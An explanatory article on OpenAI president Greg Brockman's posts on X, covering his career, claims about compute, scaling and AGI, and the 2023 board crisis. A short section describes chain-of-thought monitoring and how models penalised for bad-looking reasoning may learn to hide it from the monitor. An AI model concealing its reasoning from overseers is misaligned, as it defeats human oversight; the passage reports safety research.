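# Greg Brockman's posts on X (@gdb): compute, AGI and OpenAI's safety record

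## Who is Greg Brockman, and what does he post on X?

Greg Brockman (born 1987) is an American software engineer and the president of OpenAI, which he founded in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot with about a billion users, and the GPT models that ChatGPT runs on. It began as a non-profit laboratory and has since added a large commercial business.

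Brockman posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @gdb, where he writes about programming, OpenAI's products, computing power and the approach of human-level AI. He also posted his reaction there when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and a joint statement with Altman about the company's safety record in May 2024.

### From Stripe to the top of OpenAI

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, won a silver medal at the International Chemistry Olympiad, and dropped out of Harvard and then the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2010 he joined Stripe, a start-up whose software lets websites take card payments, and three years later he became its first chief technology officer (CTO). In his blog essay *#define CTO*, he recalled that the title only described work he was already doing, which by then included writing cultural guides, helping new colleagues settle in and running recruiting.

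He kept programming anyway. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published by the business newsletter Stratechery in September 2026, he described a 24-hour sprint in which Stripe's team finished a connection to the card networks that was supposed to take nine months. He estimated that he stayed close to the code for almost another decade after becoming CTO.

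By 2015 Brockman wanted to work on AI. Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder, sent him to talk to Altman, apparently hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay at Stripe. By Brockman's account, the two discovered in about three minutes that both were thinking of doing something in AI.

He started as OpenAI's CTO. OpenAI (2022) then created the role of president for him to combine company strategy with his "personal coding contributions on our critical path", meaning the work that everything else depends on. He has held that role since, apart from a few days in November 2023, when the board removed him as a director and he resigned, and a sabbatical from August to November 2024.

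In April 2026, Brockman temporarily took over OpenAI's products when Fidji Simo, the executive who ran them, went on medical leave. On 15 May, OpenAI made the arrangement official and added product strategy to his existing work on AI infrastructure. Wired first reported the official change, and Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026) quotes the passage.

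Simo stepped down for good in July. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) cites CNBC's description of Brockman as the "new second-in-command at OpenAI" and a Bloomberg report that Simo's duties would go to three people, including Brockman. His reach extends beyond products. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, he phoned Denise Dresser, who had been chief revenue officer for eight months, in August to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end.

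### The vocabulary of the posts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. In a 2019 blog post, Brockman and Sutskever compared an AGI to a computer, because both are useful for a wide variety of tasks (Reece, 2026). They thought its effects were as hard to predict as the internet's would have been in 1950.

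In those early years, OpenAI's founders expected a single moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived. Brockman told Stratechery that it "hasn't played out like that at all" and that AGI has become "this blurry thing" that people define for themselves. A claim that AGI is near, or already here, therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term, and short posts on X rarely include a definition.

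Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Training fits a model to its data, which takes far more calculation than running the model to produce an answer. The industry usually measures compute in chips or electrical power. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images and which suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once.

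Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI trained Astra, the model it announced in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs, its first training run on that scale. At roughly a kilowatt or more for each chip and its cooling, such a run draws at least 100 megawatts. Much of what he says about the future of AI is about who can get these chips.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It is different from capability, because a model can be very good at breaking into computer networks and do so when nobody wants it to.

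### A post about safety

Brockman at least sometimes shares OpenAI's alignment research on the account. On 8 May 2026, Brockman (2026) shared a notice from OpenAI about chain-of-thought monitoring and added "extremely interesting work from our alignment team". Many current models write out their reasoning, the "chain of thought", before they answer, and a second program can check that text for signs that the model is about to do something its users would not want.

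A known weakness of the method is that if developers penalise bad-looking reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide the reasoning without changing its behaviour, leaving the monitor with nothing to detect. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid such penalties, but it disclosed in the notice that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought and that this had affected models it had already released.

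To his credit, Brockman shared an unflattering disclosure with his followers. He added seven words of praise but nothing about how the accident happened or what it meant for people using those models.

### The engineering posts

Some of his posts are about how to build software and AI, and other engineers share a few of them long afterwards. In February 2023 he wrote that inspecting data by hand has "probably the highest value-to-prestige ratio of any activity in machine learning". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quoted the line almost two years later.

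Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Engineers mostly judge the result by a summary score, such as the share of test examples the program gets right. Reading the examples one by one reveals things the score can't show, but it is slow and brings little prestige.

In an invented example, a company trains a model to pick out urgent customer messages and tests it on 1,000 old messages, 200 of them urgent. The model correctly labels 190 of the urgent messages and 770 of the other 800, or 96% of the total. The team is pleased with this result.

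Then someone reads 50 of the messages. About ten are urgent, and every one of those ends with the line "escalated to senior staff". The company's software added that line after an employee had judged the message urgent, and the model has learned to look for it. New messages arrive without the line, so the team deletes it from the test messages and tests the model again. Now the model finds only 40 of the 200 urgent messages. It still gets 770 of the others right, for a total of 810, or 81%.

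A program that marked every message "not urgent" would score 80%. The model is nearly useless for its purpose, and this wasn't visible in the original 96% score because the test data had the same flaw as the training data. An hour of reading was enough to find the flaw.

On 30 July 2019 Brockman linked to his blog essay *How I became a machine learning practitioner* and added "Spoiler alert: you can too!" In the essay, he recounts that he spent OpenAI's first three years wanting to become a machine learning expert but made little progress, then became a practitioner in about nine months. He writes that his biggest obstacle was mental, because he had to get comfortable with being a beginner again. He thinks most good programmers who know the mathematics, or are willing to learn it, can do the same.

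The advice is sensible enough for an experienced programmer who is hesitating, but it is weak evidence about "most" programmers because it rests on one man who worked alongside some of the world's leading researchers. Tom Brown, now chief compute officer at the rival company Anthropic, replied the same day that the change is "a long slog even for legendary hackers like @gdb". He gave two reasons. Programmers ordinarily learn within seconds whether their code works, while in machine learning it takes minutes or days. Machine learning errors are also often silent, meaning that the program runs but produces a wrong number. The customer messages above are an example of this, and may explain why Brockman came to value reading the data so highly.

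By 2026 his attention had moved to working alongside AI. Willison (2026) reproduced a post on 1 August in which Brockman said that many people at OpenAI connect their ChatGPT to Slack, the workplace messaging program. Their colleagues "really don't like" it when a co-worker's ChatGPT contacts them for help with a task, even one they would gladly do if the co-worker asked. Brockman read this as a sign of how much people care about helping each other. He wrote that they want AI to "give time back" and not become "a layer separating people".

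Brockman doesn't say why people mind so much. One plausible reason is that asking for something personally takes some effort, which shows that the task matters, whereas an agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) can effortlessly send fifty requests and take up fifty colleagues' time. A company introducing such agents could let them find the right person and draft the message, but have the employee send it. Brockman gives no figures, and OpenAI's staff are hardly typical office workers. But they are probably more patient with ChatGPT than most people are, so requests that irritate them would probably irritate others too.

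### Reading the account as evidence

The Slack post deserves more trust than most of the others because it is awkward for the product. Brockman usually has an incentive to praise OpenAI's products. He runs them, and Bloomberg's billionaires index put his fortune at $25.5 billion in July 2026, the great majority of it his stake in the company. This doesn't make his posts false, and he probably believes most of what he writes about the products. But his enthusiasm would look much the same whether a new release was excellent or merely decent, so readers learn little about the release from it.

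His posts are better evidence of what OpenAI's leadership promised and what it wanted people to think on a given day. Specific claims are also better evidence than general ones, and the Stratechery interview has both kinds. OpenAI would have to defend the figure of "more than 100,000 GPUs" if chip suppliers or former staff contradicted it. But when Brockman called Astra "our most aligned model yet", he named no measurement that could prove him wrong.

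Press reports tend to write "Brockman said" whether the source is a post on X, an interview, a blog post or a memo to staff, though he is addressing a different audience each time and has more or less room to explain himself. In August 2026 he told CNBC that the departures of OpenAI executives were not unusual. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out that one day earlier he had written on his blog that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. The blog post is much more informative than the interview, but someone who saw only the interview would not have learned about it.

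When Brockman resigned in November 2023, he wrote a message to OpenAI's staff and then posted it on X, but many people read it in news stories such as *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023). Other remarks never appear on X. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported what he told staff about his gifts to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Failing to find such a remark on @gdb is therefore no reason to doubt the report.

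Many people read @gdb only through blogs, news stories and aggregators, which may omit the surrounding thread or add their own text. For example, one aggregator's copy of the May 2026 alignment post opens with several sentences of AI-written summary about monitors and accidental grading. All of that material came from OpenAI's notice, so quoting it as Brockman's view would credit him with a technical account of the problem that he never gave.

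## What does he say about compute, scaling and AGI, and how has it held up?

Brockman's main claim about the future is that compute will determine how much people, companies and countries can produce. He calls this a "compute-powered economy". Across posts and interviews, he argues that more compute gives better models, which can do more kinds of work. He expects people to want more of that work than the world's chips can supply, so whoever has the chips will get more done.

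### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are measured patterns in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. In a November 2025 interview with Fortune magazine, Brockman said "there's no bend in the scaling laws". Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, presented the remark alongside OpenAI's commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing capacity.

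A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error is its average surprise at the token that actually follows. If C is the compute used in training, and model size and data grow in step with it, the law usually takes this form:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

E is a floor set by the unpredictability of language. Researchers find A and α by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve to the results.

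Suppose the floor is 1.70, α is 0.15 and today's model has an error of 2.10. These numbers are invented but realistic. Ten times the compute multiplies the 0.40 above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. That leaves 0.28, for a total error of 1.98. A hundred times the compute brings the error down to 1.90, and a thousand times to 1.84.

"No bend" is therefore a narrower claim than it sounds. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of the error above the floor falls along a straight line, and a bend would mean that extra compute had begun to reduce the error by less than the formula predicts. Even without a bend, each step in the example takes ten times as much compute as the one before and brings a smaller improvement.

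The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a model will gain or what they will be worth. In the example, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from about 12% to 16%. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the larger model can fix a computer program, or what a customer would pay for the fix.

Brockman himself didn't expect people to love ChatGPT when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. He told Stratechery that staff already had the stronger GPT-4 and could see only flaws in GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used. The company had even paid about 200 testers to try the product.

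He also accepts that the laws are empirical. In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), an on-stage interview in April with Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia, he said "we don't necessarily have all the theory" to explain why they work. He added, "There's no wall." But a pattern nobody can fully explain might not hold at untested scales, so he can vouch only for those OpenAI has reached.

AI progress since the Fortune interview has supported his view. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, combines many standard tests into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had set a record of 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

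This is good evidence that progress at the frontier hasn't slowed, but only indirect evidence about scaling laws, which describe prediction error rather than test scores. Companies also improve their systems in ways other than scaling. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that better handling of past reasoning and context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth of the output tokens and with no change to the model itself.

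Outsiders also can't place GPT-6 Astra on a scaling curve using Brockman's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs. The compute in a training run also depends on how long the chips run and how efficiently engineers use them. Brockman gave Stratechery no duration and declined to discuss the model's internal details.

### The essay on work, and the demand for compute

In April 2026 Brockman published an essay on X about how better models would change work. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output of large ones* quotes it at length. He argues that AI has already sped up software development and will now do the same for everything else people do on a computer. He predicts that small teams will be able to do what only large ones could do before, and that how much a computer can do for its user will depend on the compute available.

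In the essay, Brockman calls the change "disruptive" and writes that institutions will change and that jobs people assumed were stable "may not hold". He admits that "we don't know exactly how it will play out" and says people need to take the downsides very seriously. The warning is honest, but he names no occupations or dates in the passage, so nobody could plan around it.

He also promises "fewer barriers between an idea and a reality". The Decoder notes that this requires people to be able to pay for the compute. If output depends on compute and compute is scarce, a rich company can buy far more than a student can. Falling prices help, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. But a month earlier, Brockman said he expects the most capable models will always be the most expensive, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

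In another X post, Brockman marvelled at what people can now create "with a little bit of compute", such as slides, marketing materials and diagrams. Astra extends that range. He told Stratechery that Astra has crossed a threshold in operating a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse. It can therefore use programs built only for people, without a special connection for each one.

In a post on 28 December 2025, Brockman claimed that demand for compute will always exceed supply because more compute speeds up people's progress towards their goals, according to a paraphrase in Blockchain.News' *AI Compute Demand Will Outstrip Supply, Says @gdb* (2025). As evidence, he cited a developer, Rafael Bittencourt, who reported using 100 billion tokens in 39 days on one laptop, an average of about 30,000 tokens a second.

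This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bittencourt paid a flat subscription fee that came to about 6% of what the same use would have cost at OpenAI's price per token. The example doesn't show how much Bittencourt would have bought at full price.

Independent estimates make a better case. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Supply has still grown rapidly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown almost twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly cost of renting a GPU also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. One would expect rents to rise in a real shortage.

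The shortage also affects OpenAI's staff. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about who gets compute. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it couldn't prioritize the product over other work.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these claims. Brockman described its business to Lin as "We buy, rent, build compute, and we resell it at a margin." Talk of permanent scarcity encourages customers to commit early and investors to pay for data centres. In a December 2025 video that OpenAI posted on X, he said, "we tried everything else, and the thing that worked was compute". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* interpreted the video partly as an attempt to justify spending far more than the company's revenue.

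The rents and demand estimates come from outside OpenAI, so the shortage of 2026 is probably real, but they can't show that demand will *always* exceed supply. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues for that in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). She appeals to the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology leads people to use more of a resource because more uses become worthwhile.

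The paradox only holds if use grows faster than efficiency. Suppose engineers halve the compute each task needs. If people then run three times as many tasks, total compute use rises by half, but if they run only one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter. AI has so far followed the first case, but it may not continue to.

### Ten billion GPUs

In a CNBC interview in September 2025, Brockman said the world would eventually need "10 billion GPUs", so that everyone could have one working for them even while they slept. TechRadar complained in the headline of *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* that he hadn't mentioned the "petawatt-scale electricity" this would take. The complaint is fair, but a petawatt is far more than 10 billion GPUs would need.

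Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia GPU. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including power for the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Excluding the rest of the data centre, these draw more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

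Ten billion GPUs drawing one kilowatt each would need 10 terawatts. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts, so the GPUs alone would need about three times current output. A petawatt, or 1,000 terawatts, would be 100 kilowatts per GPU.

Ten terawatts is still hundreds of times the power AI uses today, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put at tens of gigawatts in July 2026. When Key Context asked Brockman about the idea in 2026, he called a GPU per person "a good baseline" but said it was "not in anyone's cards". The industry was talking about 10 million or perhaps 50 million GPUs. His figure of ten billion is best read as an illustration of how much compute people could use, not as a plan to build it.

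### How fast OpenAI is growing

Brockman's claims about OpenAI's own growth are easier to check. He testified in 2026 that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times what it spent in 2025. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reported that computing capacity, as distinct from spending, had also been tripling. Epoch AI converted her electrical power figures into computing power.

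| End of year | Power, from Friar | H100-equivalents, estimated by Epoch AI | Annualised revenue, from Friar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 400,000 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million | more than $20 billion |

Tripling is a fair description of the growth in electrical power, but it understates the growth in computing power, which roughly quadrupled each year because newer chips do more work per watt.

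Friar also notes that revenue rose at the same rate as compute, and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Brockman has similarly said that ten times the compute would bring in nearly ten times the revenue. The figures fit this, but they would look much the same if revenue growth were driving the growth in compute, since a company with more revenue can rent more chips. Goldman reports that some critics doubt demand will grow fast enough to justify the investment.

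The rest of the industry is growing more slowly. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures cover new chips, while OpenAI's cover its total capacity, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

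OpenAI therefore can't keep quadrupling its compute for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if both quadrupled their compute each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world after about three and a half years. Either they slow down or the industry builds much faster. The industry is already spending close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

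OpenAI's own plans point to slower growth. Its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power would be growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

At a conference in June 2026, Brockman suggested that if the leading companies' models keep improving quickly and at about the same pace, the company with the most compute will win, according to Big Technology's paraphrase. That conclusion mostly follows from the condition, because if the models are equally good, the company that can serve the most customers has a clear advantage.

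Compute clearly helps, but it is harder to tell whether it is enough to produce the best model. Anthropic set the November record on Epoch AI's index after ending 2025 with about 70% of OpenAI's power, by OpenAI's estimate. This may not be a counterexample, because Anthropic was renting capacity quickly in 2026 and some forecasters expected the two companies to be about level by the end of the year. Meta owned more AI compute in 2025 than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up, but much of Meta's compute ran its feeds and advertising.

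### From a bet to "the AGI era"

Brockman used to talk about AGI as something in the future, and now talks about it as almost here. In their joint statement of May 2024, he and Altman wrote that the world still had to prepare for AGI. In the Fortune interview of November 2025, the "fundamental bet" was that AGI is possible at all.

His estimates then became bolder. In a 2026 podcast, excerpted in Versolexis' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said it was "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive "within the next couple years", though it would still be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others. In April he told Lin that OpenAI was "about 80% of the way there". In September he told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now".

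Part of this movement comes from a change in the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, describes AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In the podcast, Brockman talked about almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This standard is easier to meet because it leaves out nursing, building and most other physical work. Brockman also didn't say what scale the 80% is measured on.

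Brockman told Stratechery that "most people's AGI threshold" would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one, but he didn't say that any particular model is AGI. In the podcast version, he predicted that by about 2028 AI should be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. That is more useful because the term AGI is vague and people can check the prediction.

### Limits outside the data centre

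Someone could accept everything Brockman says about the models and still doubt his conclusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the models' abilities will.

Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, and AI can do two of those years of work. If more compute makes that work ten times faster, the drug arrives after 8.2 years. Another tenfold increase in compute would save only about two more months.

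Kapoor and colleagues also question how general the models' abilities are. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, Brockman's prediction about "almost any" intellectual task is unlikely to come true.

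One of Brockman's answers is that organisations can change quickly when the tools are good enough. He told Lin that during December 2025 AI coding tools went from writing 20% of a programmer's code to 80%. But programmers can test code immediately and adopt new software more readily than most people, so this is close to the best possible case for his argument.

Another answer is that AI can work on the bottlenecks themselves. He told Stratechery that about 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and that it might help clinical trials find patients they would otherwise miss. Faster recruitment would shorten trials, but not the years that doctors may need to follow the patients afterwards.

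OpenAI's leaders concede part of the objection. In January 2026 Friar named "practical adoption" as the company's focus for the year, meaning that people were not yet using all that the models could do. Brockman talks about the "change management" needed to bring a billion users to new kinds of tasks. In September he said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", a limit that more chips alone won't remove.

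Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. In software and inside OpenAI, people can already use more compute than they have, and Brockman's account fits well. In a hospital or a court, extra chips won't help much until people change the rules and their habits. His claim therefore describes OpenAI's market much better than it forecasts what whole countries will be able to produce.

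## What did he post when the board fired Sam Altman, and around his 2024 sabbatical?

In November 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, so the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. A majority of the directors could also remove another director without warning. On 16 November, four of the six decided to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board.

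The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. On Friday 17 November they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Mira Murati, chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay as president.

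### From "i quit" to "We are so back"

Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's firing. In a message to staff that he then posted on X, he recalled starting OpenAI in his apartment eight years earlier and wrote, "based on today's news, i quit". He added that he still believed in creating safe AGI that benefits everyone, but didn't explain his decision further. News reports quote the message slightly differently; Giles printed it with capital letters, while O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, kept Brockman's lower case.

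That night he posted a longer account, which appears in full in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*. "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did today," he wrote, and then set out what the two of them knew:

- On Thursday evening, Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a talk at noon on Friday.
- At noon, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon.
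- At 12:19pm, Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23pm he sent a link. He told Brockman that the board had fired Altman and was removing Brockman as a director, but that Brockman was "vital to the company" and would keep his job.
- OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. Most of the management team heard shortly afterwards, but Murati had known since the night before.

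Brockman wasn't on the noon call, so that part must come from Altman, who reposted the account.

By Sunday night, Altman and Brockman appeared to have new jobs leading a new AI research team at Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2023), announced the move after OpenAI's board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

Brockman's next post, which Marketing Mind embeds in full, began, "We are going to build something new & it will be incredible." Under "Initial leadership (more soon)" he listed five accounts, including his own and Altman's, and ended with "The mission continues." The other three belonged to Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, who had resigned from OpenAI on the Friday, according to Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to lead new AI research* (2023).

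The post makes the move sound settled, but in court in 2026 Brockman described it as one option, alongside starting a new company with Altman. The public announcement probably still helped OpenAI's staff by making their threat to resign more credible, since they had somewhere to go.

The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to bring Altman back. Brockman wrote, "Returning to OpenAI and getting back to coding tonight", and OpenAI's own account shared the post, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Returns to Company 4 Days After Being Fired*. He also posted a photograph of himself with his team and the words "We are so back", which the Indian outlet LatestLY's *We are so back* dates to Wednesday 22 November.

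The dates on these posts can differ between websites because San Francisco is eight hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in November. Anything posted there after 4pm can carry the next day's date elsewhere, which is why Friday night's timeline sometimes appears under 18 November. An archived copy of Nadella's announcement is marked 7:53am UTC on 20 November, which was 11:53pm on the 19th in San Francisco.

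OpenAI formally confirmed the new arrangement a week later. In a post that Altman (2023) shared, the company named him chief executive, Murati chief technology officer and Brockman president. The archived copy is from 1:15am UTC on 30 November, which was still 29 November in San Francisco. OpenAI listed a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, so Brockman did not regain his board seat.

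### What the timeline left out

Brockman's timeline was the first detailed public account of the dismissal, and it included names and times that other people could check. The board had given one general reason, and OpenAI declined to tell reporters what Altman had supposedly been less than candid about. Even Microsoft had learned of the decision only a minute before the public, a person told Axios.

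The details made the board look abrupt and secretive, because the directors had fired the chief executive by video call and kept their own chairman out of the meeting. According to the headline on O'Brien's report, Brockman accused the directors of "going rogue", but he didn't make that charge in the post.

But the timeline covers only the procedure. The four minutes between Sutskever's text and his link show how little warning Brockman got, though they don't show whether Altman had misled the board. Brockman may not have known the directors' reasons. According to *The blip*, a courtroom update from The Verge, he testified in 2026 that his call lasted eight minutes and that nobody told him why the board had removed him. He still took Altman's side in public within hours, before he could have weighed the case against Altman.

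Toner made that case in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation when directors raised concerns. Fortune (2024) quotes her saying that all four directors concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Fortune (2026) reported that, at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she described a pattern of behaviour, with "no one single cause", that included resistance to the board's oversight.

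In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from sworn questioning on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". The lack of warning that Brockman documented was therefore deliberate. Whether it was justified depends on whether Sutskever was right about Altman, which the timeline can't establish.

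Sutskever also criticized the board's process, calling it "rushed" and blaming the directors' inexperience, though he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, but more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, to keep the company from being destroyed.

It's hard to say how much Brockman's posts contributed to this revolt. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors were reluctant to explain themselves even in private. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

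OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In a summary published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" after a loss of trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors hadn't let Altman respond to their concerns, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). These findings support Brockman's complaint about the procedure, but not the idea that the board had no grounds for firing Altman.

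### The complaints about Brockman

The timeline also gives no reason for Brockman's removal from the board. According to The Wall Street Journal and Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, Sutskever had given the board a document alleging bullying by Brockman. They also report that Murati complained she couldn't do her job because of Brockman's ties to Altman, and that employees had often asked Altman to rein Brockman in. Hagey writes for the Journal, so the two accounts may share sources.

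Court records confirm that Sutskever wrote a separate memo critical of Brockman, which he testified he had sent to the board. MLex (2025) reported that a judge ordered Sutskever to give the memo to Musk's lawyers and noted that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman. CTech gives the deadline as 5 November 2025. None of this shows whether the allegations are true.

There is some reason for caution about Sutskever's memos. He said most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Murati. That memo also included a claim that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from Stripe. Sutskever testified that Murati had told him this and that it "didn't occur" to him to check. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The claim conflicts with Brockman's account, in which Stripe's co-founder hoped Altman would persuade him to stay.

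In the same memo, Sutskever faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected the demands outright. Brockman had therefore been a source of conflict among OpenAI's leaders long before November 2023, though Sutskever did not always blame him for it.

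Nobody outside the old board can tell how much the complaints influenced its decision about Brockman. The directors had an obvious reason to remove him even without the complaints, since he was the chairman and a close ally of Altman, whom they were firing. They may also have meant it when they called him "vital to the company", because a board can value someone's engineering and still not want him as a director. If he had stayed, he would have reported to Murati, and he may not have known then that she had complained about him.

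### What the witnesses agree on

Later testimony fits Brockman's timeline. Sutskever led the dismissal, Altman and Brockman had almost no warning, and Murati knew beforehand. But Brockman wrote only that she "found out the night prior", which makes her look like a bystander even though she had supplied much of the evidence.

The dispute is about whether Altman was dishonest and whether that justified firing him. In recorded testimony played in court in May 2026, Murati accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Brockman told the court that the board's actions were "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed". He also said that when Nadella phoned to ask whether something terrible had happened, he answered no.

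Brockman had a lot to lose as a defendant, because Musk wanted to turn OpenAI back into a pure non-profit and Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. Toner had her own decision to defend. Murati had to explain why she helped build the case against Altman and then backed his return, and she now runs a competing start-up.

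Sutskever had reasons both to protect OpenAI and to criticize it. He still owned part of the company, his stake had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he also runs a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, which might benefit if people trusted OpenAI less. His most believable statements are the ones that embarrass him, such as his admission that he didn't check what Murati told him.

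Toner, Murati and Sutskever all describe a problem with Altman's honesty, but Sutskever's account isn't independent, because he relied so heavily on Murati. Toner's complaint about the ChatGPT launch is stronger in this respect, since she was on the board at the time and knew what it had been told. The court didn't resolve the question of Altman's honesty. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

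By September 2026 Brockman had a different explanation for the crisis. He told Stratechery that "interpersonal tensions" had built up and that "we" hadn't dealt with them early enough or had the hard conversations. He didn't think ChatGPT's success had directly caused the crisis, though he thought the rising stakes had weighed on everyone. He also conceded that a couple of years earlier the company had "a lot of management debt", meaning problems it had put off fixing.

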